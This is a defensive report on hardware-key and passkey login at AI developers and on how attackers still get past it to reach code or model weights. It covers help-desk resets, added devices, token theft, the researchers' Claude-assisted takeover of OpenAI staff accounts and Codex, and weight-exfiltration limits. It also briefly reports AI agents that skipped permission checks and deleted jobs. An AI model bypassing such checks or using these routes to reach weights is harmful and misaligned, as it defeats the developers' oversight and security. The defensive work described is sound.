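The device makes a new key pair for every site. A thief who copied a site's records would get only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

At each later login:

1. The site sends a challenge, which is a long random number it has never used before.
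2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the page it is really on. The page can't change that address.
3. The browser asks the device for a credential that belongs to this site. The employee approves by touching the device, and often by entering a PIN.
4. The device signs the site's name and a digest of the browser's record. A digest is a short string that changes if anyone alters the record.
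5. The site checks the signature with the public key it saved. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

In symbols, with *H* for the digest:

signature = Sign(private key, site name + *H*(challenge, address))

The challenge stops an attacker from recording one login and replaying it later. W3C recommends using at least 16 random bytes, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ values, so the site will practically never send the same challenge twice. The address prevents a login captured on a fake site from working on the real one.

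### The same attack on a code and on a key

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer gets a message that seems to come from the IT department. It links to a perfect copy of the company's login page, at an address that differs from the real one by one letter. The fake site relays everything between the engineer and the real site in real time.

First, suppose the company uses one-time codes. The engineer types a password into the fake site, which enters it on the real site. The real site asks for a code, so the fake site asks for one too. The engineer types six digits, and the fake site passes them on within seconds. The code is correct and current, and it contains no information about which page the engineer typed it into, so the real site accepts it and issues a session token, which goes to the attacker.

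If the company requires a hardware key, the password still goes through, but the real site then sends a challenge, which the fake site relays to the engineer's browser. The browser looks for a credential that belongs to the fake address. The key has none, so the login fails. If the fake page asks for the real site's credential instead, the browser rejects the request because the page isn't on the real site.

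Even a faulty device that signed anyway wouldn't help the attacker much. The real site would reject the signed record because it would contain the phishing site's address, and the attacker couldn't change the address without invalidating the signature. W3C requires sites to check the address as a second layer of protection, in case a device fails to keep different sites' credentials separate.

At no point did the engineer have to notice the wrong letter. A rough formula shows why this matters for AI-written phishing:

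chance of a stolen login = chance that the employee completes the fake login × chance that the result works on the real site

A better message or voice can raise the share of people who are fooled, perhaps from a few per cent to nearly everyone. If those people log in with typed codes, an attacker who relays the codes quickly will almost always get in. If they use hardware keys, the attacker's chance is close to zero, however persuasive the message was. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) cites the 54% click rate for AI phishing in its case for this kind of login, but the protection doesn't depend on how many people click.

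Hardware keys also help protect against convincing phone calls. The caller who deceived Retool's employee needed the employee to read out a code, and a hardware key has no code to read out. The key must also be plugged into the computer that is logging in, or held close to it. W3C calls this proximity a key strength of the design, and warns that people can be tricked into approving a request on a device that someone else can trigger remotely.

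All this assumes that the employee's own computer has not been compromised. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed known and new attacks on the FIDO2 standards. They concluded that FIDO2's claim to resist phishing "largely holds true", and that none of the attacks they described could work remotely without first compromising the victim's system. That conclusion also depends on the account accepting no weaker login method, so a company has to switch off passwords or lose much of the benefit.

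### What happened where people used keys

In early 2017, Google began requiring all its staff, more than 85,000 people, to use physical keys instead of the one-time codes from an app they had used before. In July 2018, a spokesperson told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since then.

That is about a year and a half without a known failure, at a company that attackers want to get into. But Google didn't say how many attempts there were, or how many accounts it had lost while staff used codes, so nobody can calculate how much the keys helped. Google also couldn't have counted takeovers it never discovered. Cost was evidently no obstacle. A basic key sold for $20, so two for every employee would have cost about $3.4 million at retail, far less than training a frontier model.

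Google's *New research* (2019) compared login methods. Google and researchers from New York University and the University of California, San Diego had spent a year studying attacks on Google users' accounts. The study covered 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million users, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*.

| Extra proof at login | Automated attacks blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
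|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The row for keys comes from HotHardware's *Google Preaches Importance Of Basic Account Hygiene To Combat Hackers*. Questions such as where the user last signed in did far worse than keys and could block as little as 10% of phishing.

The targeted column is the one that matters for an AI developer. Those attackers were criminal groups that charged around $750 to break into one account. They posed as relatives, colleagues, officials or Google itself, and could keep trying for more than a month after a first failure. Blocking 90% of such attacks sounds good until one thinks about a whole team. If an attacker tries ten employees and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack gets through is

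1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 65% with phone prompts

1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 94% with codes by text message

The 100% figure for keys deserves some caution. Google reported that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but it didn't say how many such users there were. It estimated that only about one user in a million faces this kind of attack, and few people owned keys in 2019, so the figure could be based on only a few people. Those users had also chosen to use keys, and were probably more careful than most. The way keys work is a stronger reason to believe the result than Google's count is.

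#### The attack on Cloudflare

The clearest real test of hardware keys was a phishing attack on the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) describes how, on 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute. Some employees' relatives received them too. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at a plausible address that the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page sent whatever people typed straight to the attacker and then asked for a one-time code, as in the relay example.

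Three Cloudflare employees, about 4% of the known recipients, entered their passwords. That rate is close to the roughly 3% who entered credentials on fake login pages in Hydari and colleagues' university campaigns. The attacker then tried to log in with the correct passwords and failed, because every Cloudflare application required a hardware key. Cloudflare had used only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021, about 17 months before the attack (Cloudflare, 2022).

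Employees started reporting the messages almost at once, and within about three minutes the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the page. But the attacker still got three passwords, and if Cloudflare had relied on typed codes instead of hardware keys, those three logins would probably have worked. The page was also designed to install remote-control software on the victim's computer. Nobody reached that stage, and Cloudflare says its own controls would have stopped the installation.

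The communications company Twilio was breached in a very similar attack at about the same time. Cloudflare and Twilio differed in more than their keys, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the keys. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits with the defence. Even so, the logins to the three Cloudflare accounts failed even though the passwords were correct, which is direct evidence that the keys protected those accounts.

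#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Google's comparison using recent attacks. Newer evidence is mostly about how many accounts have this protection and how common relay attacks have become.

Microsoft's November 2025 progress report put phishing-resistant login at 99.6% of users and devices inside the company. *Securing our future* (Microsoft, 2026) put it at 99.97% by July 2026. If Microsoft counted the same way both times, the share not covered fell from 40 in every 10,000 to three. Phishing-resistant login includes more than hardware keys, though, and these figures measure only coverage. Microsoft didn't report the number of stolen logins alongside them.

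Relay attacks, which Cloudflare called sophisticated in 2022, now reach large numbers of people. Daily Security Review's *Microsoft* reports one that hit 35,000 users in 26 countries. The TA419 group used a relay against AI policy experts in 2026, so anyone targeting an AI developer should be able to use one too.

Microsoft said in 2025 that multi-factor login can block over 99% of attacks on identities, but that figure is a poor measure of how well it stops targeted attacks. More than 97% of the attacks were simple password guessing, according to a summary of Microsoft's data by the security company SOCRadar. Relays, token theft and other more sophisticated methods made up less than 3%. A login system that stopped all the guessing and only two-thirds of the rest would still block 99% of attacks.

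Microsoft's annual threat report for 2026 still ranks phishing-resistant login and passkeys among the best safeguards, though Microsoft (2026) also sells login systems. W3C approved the latest version of the standard, which centres on the checks on the challenge and the address, on 25 August 2026.

### Passkeys on phones and in the cloud

Most people now encounter this technology as a "passkey", the same kind of credential stored on a phone, a laptop or a separate hardware key, or in a password manager. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, estimates that five billion are in use. All passkeys resist fake sites in the same way, because the browser and the site follow the same steps. They differ in how easily someone could copy the private key.

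| Type | Where the private key is | Main added risk | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware key | Inside a device that does little else | Loss or theft of the device | A PIN, and a second registered key |
| Passkey tied to one phone or laptop | On that machine | Malware on the same machine | Company-managed machines that run only approved software |
| Synced passkey | On several machines, with a copy in the cloud | Takeover of the cloud account or one of the machines | A hardware key on the cloud account, or a ban on synced passkeys for sensitive systems |

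Syncing passkeys lets someone who loses a phone sign in on another device. But it could also put an engineer's work passkey on a home computer, or in a personal cloud account that the company doesn't control and that may have a weaker login. An attacker who couldn't phish the work account might go after the personal one.

Standards bodies have nevertheless come to accept synced passkeys. In 2024 NIST said that protecting a private key had traditionally meant making it impossible to export or clone, but that "this paradigm is starting to change", according to Biometric Update's *NIST issues guidance to fit passkeys into digital identity recommendations*. NIST's current digital identity guidelines include synced passkeys. That seems right for the general public, whose realistic alternative is often a reused password. The case is weaker for the few people with access to a frontier model's weights,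 because their employer can afford to buy them separate keys and replace lost ones.

A company can restrict which devices its staff use. When an employee registers a device, the site can ask for a signed certificate that identifies the model, and accept only models on its list. Each credential also indicates whether it can be backed up. W3C gives the example of an employer that mails a preconfigured key to a worker and sends a temporary PIN separately.

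### Which AI developers say they use hardware keys?

Anthropic is the most specific about model weights. In May 2025 it published a report on the measures behind ASL-3, the security standard it had adopted for its more capable models. Any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key and get a second person's approval, among other limits. The report also lists hardware keys among Anthropic's general access controls, but doesn't specify whether every employee needs one for ordinary work such as email.

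OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, told SecurityBrief in 2026 that YubiKeys, a brand of hardware key, are "a standard part of how we protect OpenAI employees". Yubico, which makes them, says OpenAI also uses them to protect its infrastructure. "Standard" could mean required for everyone or just usual, and neither Stuckey nor Yubico says whether OpenAI also accepts a phone or a synced passkey.

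| Company | Who uses them | What the company has said | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All staff, then over 85,000 | Physical keys required | 2018 |
| Anthropic | Any employee who needs access to model weights | Physical key required | May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Employees, extent not stated | Hardware keys a "standard part" of their protection | 2026 |

Google's statement is the broadest and also the oldest. It dates from 2018 and concerned Google's own workforce, so it doesn't show what researchers at Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, use today. Any of these companies could remove the remaining doubt by publishing the share of staff accounts that accept only phishing-resistant login, as Microsoft does.

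OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting for customers that replaces passwords with passkeys or hardware keys. From June 2026, the setting was compulsory for individual members of a programme that gives verified security specialists access to OpenAI's most capable models for cyber work. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resists phishing. According to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, OpenAI at first accepted software passkeys for the programme but later required hardware-backed ones.

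For accounts with this setting, OpenAI also turned off recovery by email and text message, and its support staff can't restore a lost login. Users have to keep a backup passkey, a spare hardware key or a recovery key. A developer would find it harder to be that strict with its own engineers, who need to get back to work when they lose a key.

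## How can an attacker still get in where staff use hardware keys?

A hardware key protects only the login, so an attacker can target other ways of getting access. One is the earlier step of deciding which devices count as the employee's. Another is the session token that the system issues after login, which works without the key. Some systems also accept an older login method, or give access through an application that an employee once approved. Most of the documented attacks of this kind hit companies that relied on codes or app prompts, so they show that these routes exist but not how often they would work against a company that requires keys.

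### A help desk that resets the login

People lose keys, so every company needs a way to recover accounts. The help desk that handles recovery can usually issue a new password or cancel the old second factor. An attacker who deceives the help desk can therefore get a working login without the key.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, says its help desk reset login credentials for an attacker in 2023, and it has sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran the help desk. According to The Record, Clorox's rules required agents to verify callers with an identity tool, or to ask for a manager's name and a username if the tool was unavailable. According to the lawsuit, an agent reset two passwords for the attacker without asking any questions. SecurityWeek reports Clorox's claim that agents also reset the second proof of identity for two login systems. The attacker called several times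 on the same day about the same employee, and no agent questioned the repeated calls, according to CISO2CISO's account of the filing.

TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* reports that Clorox had to pause manufacturing and process orders by hand for weeks, and that it is seeking $380 million from Cognizant. These are Clorox's allegations, though they come with partial transcripts of the calls. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably.

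Accounts of the Clorox case mention text-message codes but not hardware keys. Keys alone wouldn't have protected the company, though, because a help-desk agent who will cancel one kind of second factor for a stranger will probably cancel another.

The written backup procedure was also weak, because an agent who followed it would have accepted a caller who knew a username and a manager's name. In *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), Mandiant tells help desks to refuse callers who offer only an employee number, a social security number or a manager's name, because criminals already have such details from earlier thefts. It also tells agents to call the employee back on a known number before any password reset and to get the manager's approval through a separate channel. When the risk is high, it adds a live video call in which the employee holds an identity card next to their face.

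The video call is the weakest of these checks because an impostor can now swap faces live. Mandiant presents it as a temporary measure and combines it with the others. If a video call isn't possible, Mandiant suggests that the employee come in person. For the few people who can reach model weights, it would be better to require this every time. If each of them also had a second registered key, losing one would rarely lead to a call.

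An AI caller can keep phoning the help desk until an agent agrees to reset an account. If agents wrongly comply with one fraudulent call in 20, an attacker who makes 20 independent calls has a 64% chance of at least one reset. The help desk can make later calls less likely to succeed by putting a visible warning on the account after the first failed check, so that the next agent knows somebody has already tried.

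### Adding the attacker's own device

Most accounts accept more than one device, and employees often add new ones. If an attacker adds one, every signature it makes is valid. The attacker then has their own phishing-resistant login, which keeps working after the employee changes the password.

Mandiant reported a wave of voice phishing attacks in January 2026, by groups connected with the name ShinyHunters. The callers posed as IT support and asked employees to update their login settings on a website, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Use Vishing to Impersonate IT Staff* (2026). The websites imitated the employees' company login pages and collected passwords and codes. The attackers used these to add their own devices, then copied data and internal messages from cloud services and demanded money, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Silent Push's *Special Alert* reported that more than 100 organisations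 were targeted, but it is unclear how many the attackers got into.

This wave of attacks supports the use of hardware keys, because the attackers succeeded where logins depended on codes. Mandiant stresses that they exploited no flaw in any product. The same callers could still get into a company that requires keys for everyday logins but accepts a texted code when somebody registers a new key.

A company can close this gap by letting employees add a device only in person or with a key they already have, and by accepting only devices it has issued. Mandiant advises companies under attack to temporarily stop all new device registrations. Silent Push recommends searching the login records for a new device followed immediately by a login from an unfamiliar address. Automatic emails warning employees about new devices should also go to the security team, because an intruder in an employee's mailbox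 can delete the warning. Mandiant lists the deletion of security notices among the things to watch for.

The wave fits a wider move from email to the telephone. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that email phishing accounted for only 6% of intrusions in 2025, and says attackers turned to voice phishing as automated email defences improved. Email's share can also fall because other attacks have grown, so the figure doesn't prove that email phishing declined. It does suggest that excellent email filters address only the smaller part of a developer's problem.

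### Falling back to a weaker login

Companies often introduce hardware keys without removing older login methods. An account that accepts either a key or a texted code is as easy to phish as one that accepts only codes, because the attacker can simply ask for the code. The share of accounts that accept only keys therefore matters much more than the share of employees who have one.

No public report seems to describe a break-in by exactly this route at a company that required hardware keys. The closest case is Clorox, where, according to TechRadar, attackers changed the phone numbers that received login codes. But texted codes may have been the ordinary login method for those accounts rather than a fallback.

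Mandiant recommends removing text messages, phone calls, app prompts and email as ways of proving identity. Exceptions will probably cause more trouble than the rule itself, since a new employee may be waiting for a key or an old internal program may not work with one. A developer can give each exception an expiry date and allow no exceptions for accounts that could give an attacker a path to the model weights.

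### Approving an outside application

Many applications ask for permission to read a person's email, files or customer records, and an attacker can trick an employee into approving a malicious one. The service then issues that application its own token, which gives it access until someone cancels the token. A hardware key doesn't prevent this, because the employee can log in with the key on the genuine site and then approve the attacker's application.

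Google described a group it calls UNC6040, which used voice phishing to get into companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. The callers persuaded employees to approve an altered version of Data Loader, a program for moving Salesforce data in bulk, and the group then copied the records.

Google later disclosed that similar activity had affected one of its Salesforce databases in June 2025. The database was unrelated to Google's AI models, and the thieves took mostly public contact details for small and medium-sized businesses. Google had required its staff to use hardware keys since 2017, but it didn't explain the intrusion step by step, so outsiders can't tell whether the employee involved used one. This is still probably the closest publicly known case to a phone call getting around hardware keys at a company that builds frontier models.

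AI products can also give attackers a way in. Zenity Labs, a security firm, found a flaw in OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents and named the flaw AgentForger. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one click on a link could have created an AI agent inside the victim's organisation, with an employee's access and no need to ask for approval. Because the attack required only a click, click rates from phishing experiments would have been an almost direct measure of the danger. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026.

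The usual protection is to let only administrators approve applications, from a short list of permitted ones, and to give each application only the permissions it needs. That leaves fewer people to deceive, though attackers know who they are. Mandiant has seen callers pose as a supplier's support staff to persuade help desks to approve malicious applications. It tells help desk agents to end such calls and contact the company's account manager at that supplier, using details already on file.

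### Stealing the session token

A hardware key makes no difference once harmful software on an employee's machine has copied a session token.

In mid-2026, a free program sent its users' login tokens for Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, to an attacker for about a month, according to The Hacker News. The program let people operate Codex from a web page. It worked as advertised and had more than 29,000 downloads a week. The harmful code arrived in an update roughly a month after the program first appeared. It was not in the public copy of the source code, so a careful engineer who read that copy would have found nothing wrong.

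After the TanStack attack of May 2026, OpenAI cancelled sessions and replaced credentials and signing certificates, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*. OpenAI hasn't said whether the stolen credentials included session tokens.

Replacing every credential involved in an attack is harder than it sounds. The software company Grafana Labs, a victim of the same campaign, believed it had done so, but wrote "We missed one" in its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

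Companies can make tokens expire sooner and tie them to the machine that received them. Cutting a token's lifetime from 30 days to eight hours reduces the time a stolen copy works by a factor of 90. But malware still on the machine can copy the next token, so a short lifetime helps most when the company also limits which software can run and detects infections quickly. For the most sensitive actions, a system can require the hardware key again, so that a copied token alone is not enough.

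### Personal accounts and home computers

An employer can't impose its login rules on an employee's private mailbox or family computer. These are useful to an attacker if the employee has stored work passwords in either one or sometimes works from the computer.

In one of the best-known cases, in 2022, attackers installed software that records keystrokes on the home computer of an engineer at LastPass, which makes a password manager. They captured the master password for the engineer's work vault after the engineer had passed a multi-factor login. The vault gave them access to the company's backups. Only four engineers had that access. LastPass didn't describe the second factor as a hardware key. No comparable case at an AI developer is public, though SweetSpecter emailed OpenAI employees at their personal accounts.

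Mandiant recommends allowing only company-managed computers to connect. If an employee has to use another machine, it suggests restricting them to viewing pages in a browser, blocking downloads and ending sessions early. A developer has little reason to allow even this limited access for engineers who work closely with model weights. It could also buy hardware keys to protect those engineers' private email, which would cost less than an hour of an engineer's time.

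### How researchers reached OpenAI's code without deceiving anyone

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron took over ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees, with help from Claude. They didn't send a phishing message or make a phone call, and the employees didn't have to click on anything.

*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes an attack that used two software flaws. The first was in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, and it let the researchers take control of the forum's server. The second was in the system that lets people sign in to the forum with their OpenAI account. With control of the forum, the researchers could use this flaw to access the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there, including OpenAI staff.

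One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The researchers told that employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to internal code to prove they had got in, and then stopped. They avoided reading anything sensitive. They had first looked at the forum less than 72 hours earlier, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

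Some reports mention a single employee account, but Hacktron wrote "multiple" in its post, which Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes. OpenAI hasn't publicly described the login flaw, so the details come from Hacktron, which sells security tools and benefits from the attention. But OpenAI fixed the flaw about 14 hours after the report and paid the researchers $6,500 for finding it, so the main facts are solid.

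The reports don't say whether the employees used hardware keys. It wouldn't have mattered, because the researchers never had to log in as the employee.

#### Why one account opened so much

When somebody connects an AI assistant to another service, that service issues a token that lets the assistant act on the person's behalf. If an engineer has connected five services, an attacker who takes over the assistant account can use all five without logging in to any of them. Hacktron said the accounts it could have reached might also have given access to Slack, the workplace chat service, and to email.

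An assistant that can read the code, the discussion about the code and the engineer's mail is much more useful than one that can't. But an attacker who breaks into its account could find the inside knowledge that impostors usually lack, and use it to make later deception more convincing.

Developers can limit the damage in several ways. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that a login for a public forum should never lead to work accounts, and that OpenAI's design was a worse failure than the unpatched forum. In the Chinese business-news report *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, 李 recommends managing an AI agent's credentials almost as strictly as an administrator's. In its general advice on tokens, Mandiant recommends making them short-lived, restricting each to one resource, and requiring two approvals for changes to important code. Requiring two approvals would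 have stopped a hijacked account from changing OpenAI's code on its own, but the account could still have read the code, which is what a thief would want.

#### Deception compared with a technical attack

A technical flaw can expose everyone who uses the affected system at once, without a strange call that an uneasy employee might report. Trent says the researchers tried the same kind of flaw on several other well-known companies, and that by Hacktron's account only one of them, Shopify, noticed. The campaign cost less than $3,000 in model fees. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, reported that Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, said anyone can now carry out an attack like this with a $200-a-month subscription.

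Fredrikson's remark leaves out how much the three researchers contributed. They chose the target, found the login flaw and decided how to combine it with the attack on the forum. Claude mainly contributed working code for the forum attack, which depended on having the newest model. Claude Opus 4.8 had failed to produce it over several sessions, while Opus 5 succeeded within hours of its release.

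This matters for an agent weaker than its target's models. Such an agent can already write a convincing email, but in July 2026 a model one generation behind the newest couldn't write the code for this attack. That may change as weaker models improve.

OpenAI closed its part of the flaw in 14 hours, so the same attack will not work again. Nobody can fix a busy person's willingness to help a colleague, so a caller who fails today can try somebody else tomorrow. This one case does not show that technical attacks have made deception unimportant, because Hacktron looked for flaws at several AI companies and published the success, while nobody has published a similar count of phone calls.

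### Where a better voice or message helps

Cloned voices and AI-written messages make some of these routes easier and have no effect on others.

| Way in | Effect of a cloned voice or AI-written message | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk reset | Moderate, and growing | Agents don't know most callers' voices, but some checks rely on a face or on a manager's spoken approval |
| New device | Moderate | The caller has to persuade an employee, unless adding a device requires an existing key |
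| Weaker login method | Large where codes still work, none elsewhere | The employee can read out or type a code |
| Outside application | Large | The employee's consent is all the attacker needs |
| Session-token theft | Moderate at the start, none afterwards | A message can get malware installed, but a poisoned update needs no message |
| Personal accounts | Large | Company filters and rules don't cover them |
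| Flaws in software | None | Nobody has to believe anything |

Attackers have often succeeded without AI. The Clorox caller seems to have needed only a telephone. Prabhjyot Kaur, an analyst at the research firm Everest Group, said of that case that attackers start with whatever takes the least effort and move on to cloned voices or deepfakes "only if simple tricks fail". If Kaur is right, the public record understates how much cloning would matter at an AI developer. Simple tricks already fail at a company with strict checks, so it should expect better imitations sooner than a company like Clorox.

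## How far is one employee's account from the model weights?

An attacker who takes over an ordinary employee's account at an AI developer can probably read a good deal of code, research notes and plans. Copying the weights should be much harder, because developers protect them with controls that still apply after someone has logged in. How close the attacker gets depends mostly on whose account it is. A recruiter's account may give no route to the weights, while an engineer who runs the company's models may need only one colleague's approval to access the weights.

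### What stops a thief who has a valid login

Most accounts don't have permission to open the weights. Even people who work with a model every day seldom need to copy it. RAND points out that most uses don't require unrestricted access to the weights, so a company can give its staff an interface that runs the model without letting them download it. An attacker with one of these accounts could query the model but not download the weights.

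*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's own document, describes an incident at Anthropic in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. They never got to the weights. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the breach, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

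Limiting access to the weights doesn't help if somebody has left a second copy in a less guarded place. Stealing such a copy is one of the 38 routes RAND lists. Lisa Thiergart said in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but would probably move towards keeping them only in data centres. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic also divides its network, so an intruder on a less sensitive system can't easily move to a more sensitive one.

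Anthropic allows logins to systems containing weights only from approved machines that it manages, and it rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations. A stolen session token should therefore be useless on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker has to work through the employee's machine, where only approved software can run. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) claims only that this software restriction blocks "less sophisticated malware", so the company also has to watch what approved programs do.

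Two-person approval is the control most directly aimed at a stolen account. Employees who want access to the weights must use their hardware key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access expires automatically. An attacker therefore has to deceive a second person. This is easier in one respect than deceiving the first, because the request comes from a colleague's real account through the company's own system, so the sender looks genuine. The approver would discover the fraud by calling the colleague, and might also notice it from the stated reason if they know what the colleague is working on. People who approve dozens of routine requests a day will probably stop reading the reasons, so a company should keep access requests rare.

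Monitoring may catch a thief who gets past the other controls. Anthropic collects its security logs centrally, runs automated checks for unusual activity and sets up decoys, which are fake systems or files that nobody has a reason to touch. Decoys should work well against someone using a stolen account, because a thief has to look around for things that the engineer would know how to find.

But the same commentary describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic found out when one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping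 the checks. However, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's admission that this monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters. The gap concerns AI agents, and Anthropic may well watch logins and outgoing data more closely. Still, someone who had taken over that employee's account might have been able to use unmonitored agents.

### How long would a terabyte take to leave?

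A limit on outgoing data can still help after an attacker has got past everything else. The time a copy takes to leave is its size divided by the rate. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a good home connection:

8 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

| Outgoing rate | One terabyte | Five terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
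| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 46 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1.3 years |

Anthropic calls its weights "multi-terabyte", so the right-hand column is probably the more realistic one.

The same sum gives the highest rate a company can allow if it wants to notice a theft before it finishes:

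highest safe rate = size of the weights / time needed to notice

If the weights take up one terabyte, a team that notices a theft within a day can stop it before the copy is complete by limiting outgoing data to 93 megabits per second. A team that needs 30 days would have to set the limit at 3.1 megabits per second. RAND says most of the groups behind advanced attacks persist for years before anyone discovers them, and a team that took a year to notice would need a limit of about 0.25 megabits per second. Assuming a year is probably too pessimistic, because a steady stream of outgoing data is easier to spot than an intruder who does very little.

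On machines that serve customers, the limit on outgoing data has to be high enough to let the model's answers through. Suppose a cluster answers 10,000 people at once and sends each of them 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. It would send 32 megabits of legitimate text per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in under three days. RAND lists the need to keep models constantly available online among the reasons they are hard to isolate. On these machines, the company can compare the amount of data going out with the number of answers the model has given. Clusters used only for research can have a much lower limit.

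The copy may also be smaller than the original. Storing each number less precisely can cut the size to a quarter, with some loss of quality, which reduces the 22 hours to less than six. A developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing, and apply it to the whole environment so that an attacker can't get around it by using several machines.

Other controls make the limit more effective. Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy 45 gigabytes in that time. If the transfer stops when the session expires, copying a terabyte would take 23 sessions, each with a new login.

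Anthropic doesn't give its actual rate limits. In 2025 it called them preliminary and said it expected them eventually to be low enough that copying the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

None of this protects small files. Ten megabytes of research notes would get out in 80 seconds even at the slowest rate in the table.

### RAND's five levels of security

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defined a security level to match each one:

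1. SL1 should stop amateurs.
2. SL2 should stop professional criminals who attack whatever is easy.
3. SL3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and many insiders.
4. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies.
5. SL5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations.

Each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can. RAND's experts scored how feasible each of the 38 routes was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired also work through people, but RAND put them in a separate category from social engineering.

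RAND's scores are of limited use to an AI developer assessing the risk of deception, because each score covers one operation against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. A company that requires hardware keys and second approvals should be harder to deceive. But the scores reflect what was feasible in 2024, before current voice and language models, and an attacker who tries repeatedly has a better chance than the score for one attempt suggests.

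RAND also counted an attack as successful only if it moved the attacker closer to the weights. Running code on a random employee's machine with no useful permissions was a failure by that definition, and clicks and stolen passwords would often be failures too.

The experts agreed fairly closely about digital routes, including social engineering, and about less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about bribery and similar methods, but most saw insiders as a significant source of risk. This also matters for phishing, because someone using a stolen employee account starts with that employee's permissions.

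Later work has built on these levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements for data centres. Even this level, the highest anyone has defined, aims only for security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scheme to the techniques behind AI progress, listing 44 routes of attack and defining five levels of their own. Another RAND report examined how to make developers follow security standards, using lessons from the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. It concluded that inspection and enforcement are as necessary as the requirements.

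### Which thieves does Anthropic expect to stop?

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect weights against most attackers, and the company says fairly precisely which ones.

| Meant to stop | Not meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
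| State hacking that isn't aimed at particular companies | Insiders working for a state |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access, or can request it for a limited time |

The last row excludes more people than it appears to. Anthropic calls employees "sophisticated insiders" if they can access systems that process the weights, whatever their technical skill. The standard therefore covers dishonest employees only if they have no approved way to reach the weights. Anthropic broadened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its change log.

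The standard is meant to stop a criminal who has stolen such an engineer's account, but not the engineer, and the two have the same permissions. Anthropic has to tell them apart by things the criminal lacks, such as the engineer's laptop, the hardware key and an approved network location. If the criminal controls the laptop while the engineer is logged in, most of those differences disappear, and protection then depends largely on the second approver and the limit on outgoing data.

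Anthropic has changed its reason for the exclusions, and the new one is more worrying, though also more candid. In 2025 Anthropic wrote in its policy that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make the excluded outside attackers much more dangerous. By February 2026 it said that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more security investment than it had yet made.

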